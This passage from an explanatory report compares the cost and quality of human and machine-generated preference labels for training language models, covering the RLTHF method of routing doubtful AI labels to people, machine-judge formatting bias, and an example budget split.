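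Banerjee and colleagues estimated the human price from a different dataset, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, by dividing its labor cost of at least $60,000 by the number of examples. Their conclusions hold for prices between $1.00 and $1.60. If a human-labeled pair cost only 10 cents, however, 10,000 of them would cost $1,000, and human data would give better helpfulness for two of the three models at an equal budget. Such a low price is unlikely for the best human dataset in the study, since its examples averaged more than 1,000 tokens.

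Human data also varied in quality. Models trained on preference pairs inferred from Reddit votes scored lower on helpfulness than they had before that training. People upvote funny or visible comments as well as useful ones, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. All the machine-generated text came from one small model, and all its labels came from one judge, which may explain why the gains stopped so early. A stronger generator could allow larger gains.

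The experiment also didn't test human demonstrations, because its SFT stage reused the preferred answers from the pairs. Comparisons usually cost less than demonstrations, but they cost more here, where machines did the work. For helpfulness, generating all the text cost $15.56, while judging it cost $1,052.67. Even with one vote per pair instead of 32, judging would have cost about twice as much as generating the text. The judge was a larger model and wrote out its reasoning, so other setups would give a different ratio.

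A developer can avoid the cost of judging answers by always preferring the one from the larger of two models, as Geng and colleagues did. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers, generating the data also took only about 6 percent of the computation needed for the original Tülu 3 pairs. The risk is that the model being trained learns the larger model's habits.

### Sending selected pairs to people

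If machines label most pairs correctly, human judgments are worth most on the pairs they get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, try to find those pairs automatically. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. For each pair, they then calculate

$$\Delta = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer GPT-4o preferred. A large positive $\Delta$ means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. Suppose the reward model gives GPT-4o's choice a score of 0.3 and the other answer 1.1. Then $\Delta$ is −0.8, and the label is suspect.

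The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative values and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. It then trains a new reward model on the machine labels that look most reliable and on the human labels, which are repeated four times to give them more weight. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

The researchers simulated the human labelers with two existing datasets, HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries. Human labels for 6 percent of HH-RLHF raised accuracy at predicting the reference preferences from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. Human labels for 7 percent of the summary dataset raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 percent. Without human labels, repeating the process barely improved accuracy. The table shows how often models trained with DPO on each set of labels beat the SFT model, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

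| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The last two rows show a problem with the claimed saving. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the 20 to 25 percent that it disagreed with. They used the corrected labels both as the truth and as their simulated labelers' answers. A developer who bought only 6 percent of the labels couldn't correct them this way, and real labelers would be less consistent. The correction also favors the method, because the method depends on a reward model's ability to predict the labels.

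The advantage over random selection is more convincing, because both methods received the same number of corrected human labels. Even so, 6 percent of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 judgments, which would cost $12,600 at $1.30 each, compared with $209,000 for the full dataset. The researchers recommend buying the labels in at least two batches, since the first batch changes which pairs look doubtful.

### What human money should still buy

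Human judgments can improve many machine labels at once if the model doing the labeling gets them as instructions or examples. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, models received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, plus up to eight labeled pairs, before judging a new pair. Paying people to write clear guidelines and carefully label a small reference set can therefore be a better use of money than paying them for thousands of routine comparisons.

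A developer also needs people to find biases that several machine judges share. *Judging the Judges* (2026) presented the same content either as plain prose or with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time, while four of five model judges almost always chose it. The human figure comes from only 30 pairs and could be off by about 13 points, but the gap is much larger. Without an audit, preference optimization could amplify this bias without the developer noticing.

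Most of the remaining money should go to answers the model can't supply. For almost half of the prompts in the study by Yang and colleagues, none of the four model answers was good enough, so even a perfect ranking would not have produced a usable demonstration. Editing a failed answer can produce both a demonstration and a preference pair. For a personal style or an organization's way of working, a few written demonstrations may help more than hundreds of comparisons.

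With $10,000, for example, a developer could spend $400 on about 39,000 machine-made helpfulness pairs at the price in *Human or Synthetic?*. Another $1,560 would pay for three people to judge each of 400 audit pairs at $1.30 per judgment. The remaining $8,000 or so would buy 400 expert edits or demonstrations at $20 each. No experiment here has tested such a split. If the audit showed that the machine judge was too unreliable for the task, the developer would have to spend more on human comparisons.
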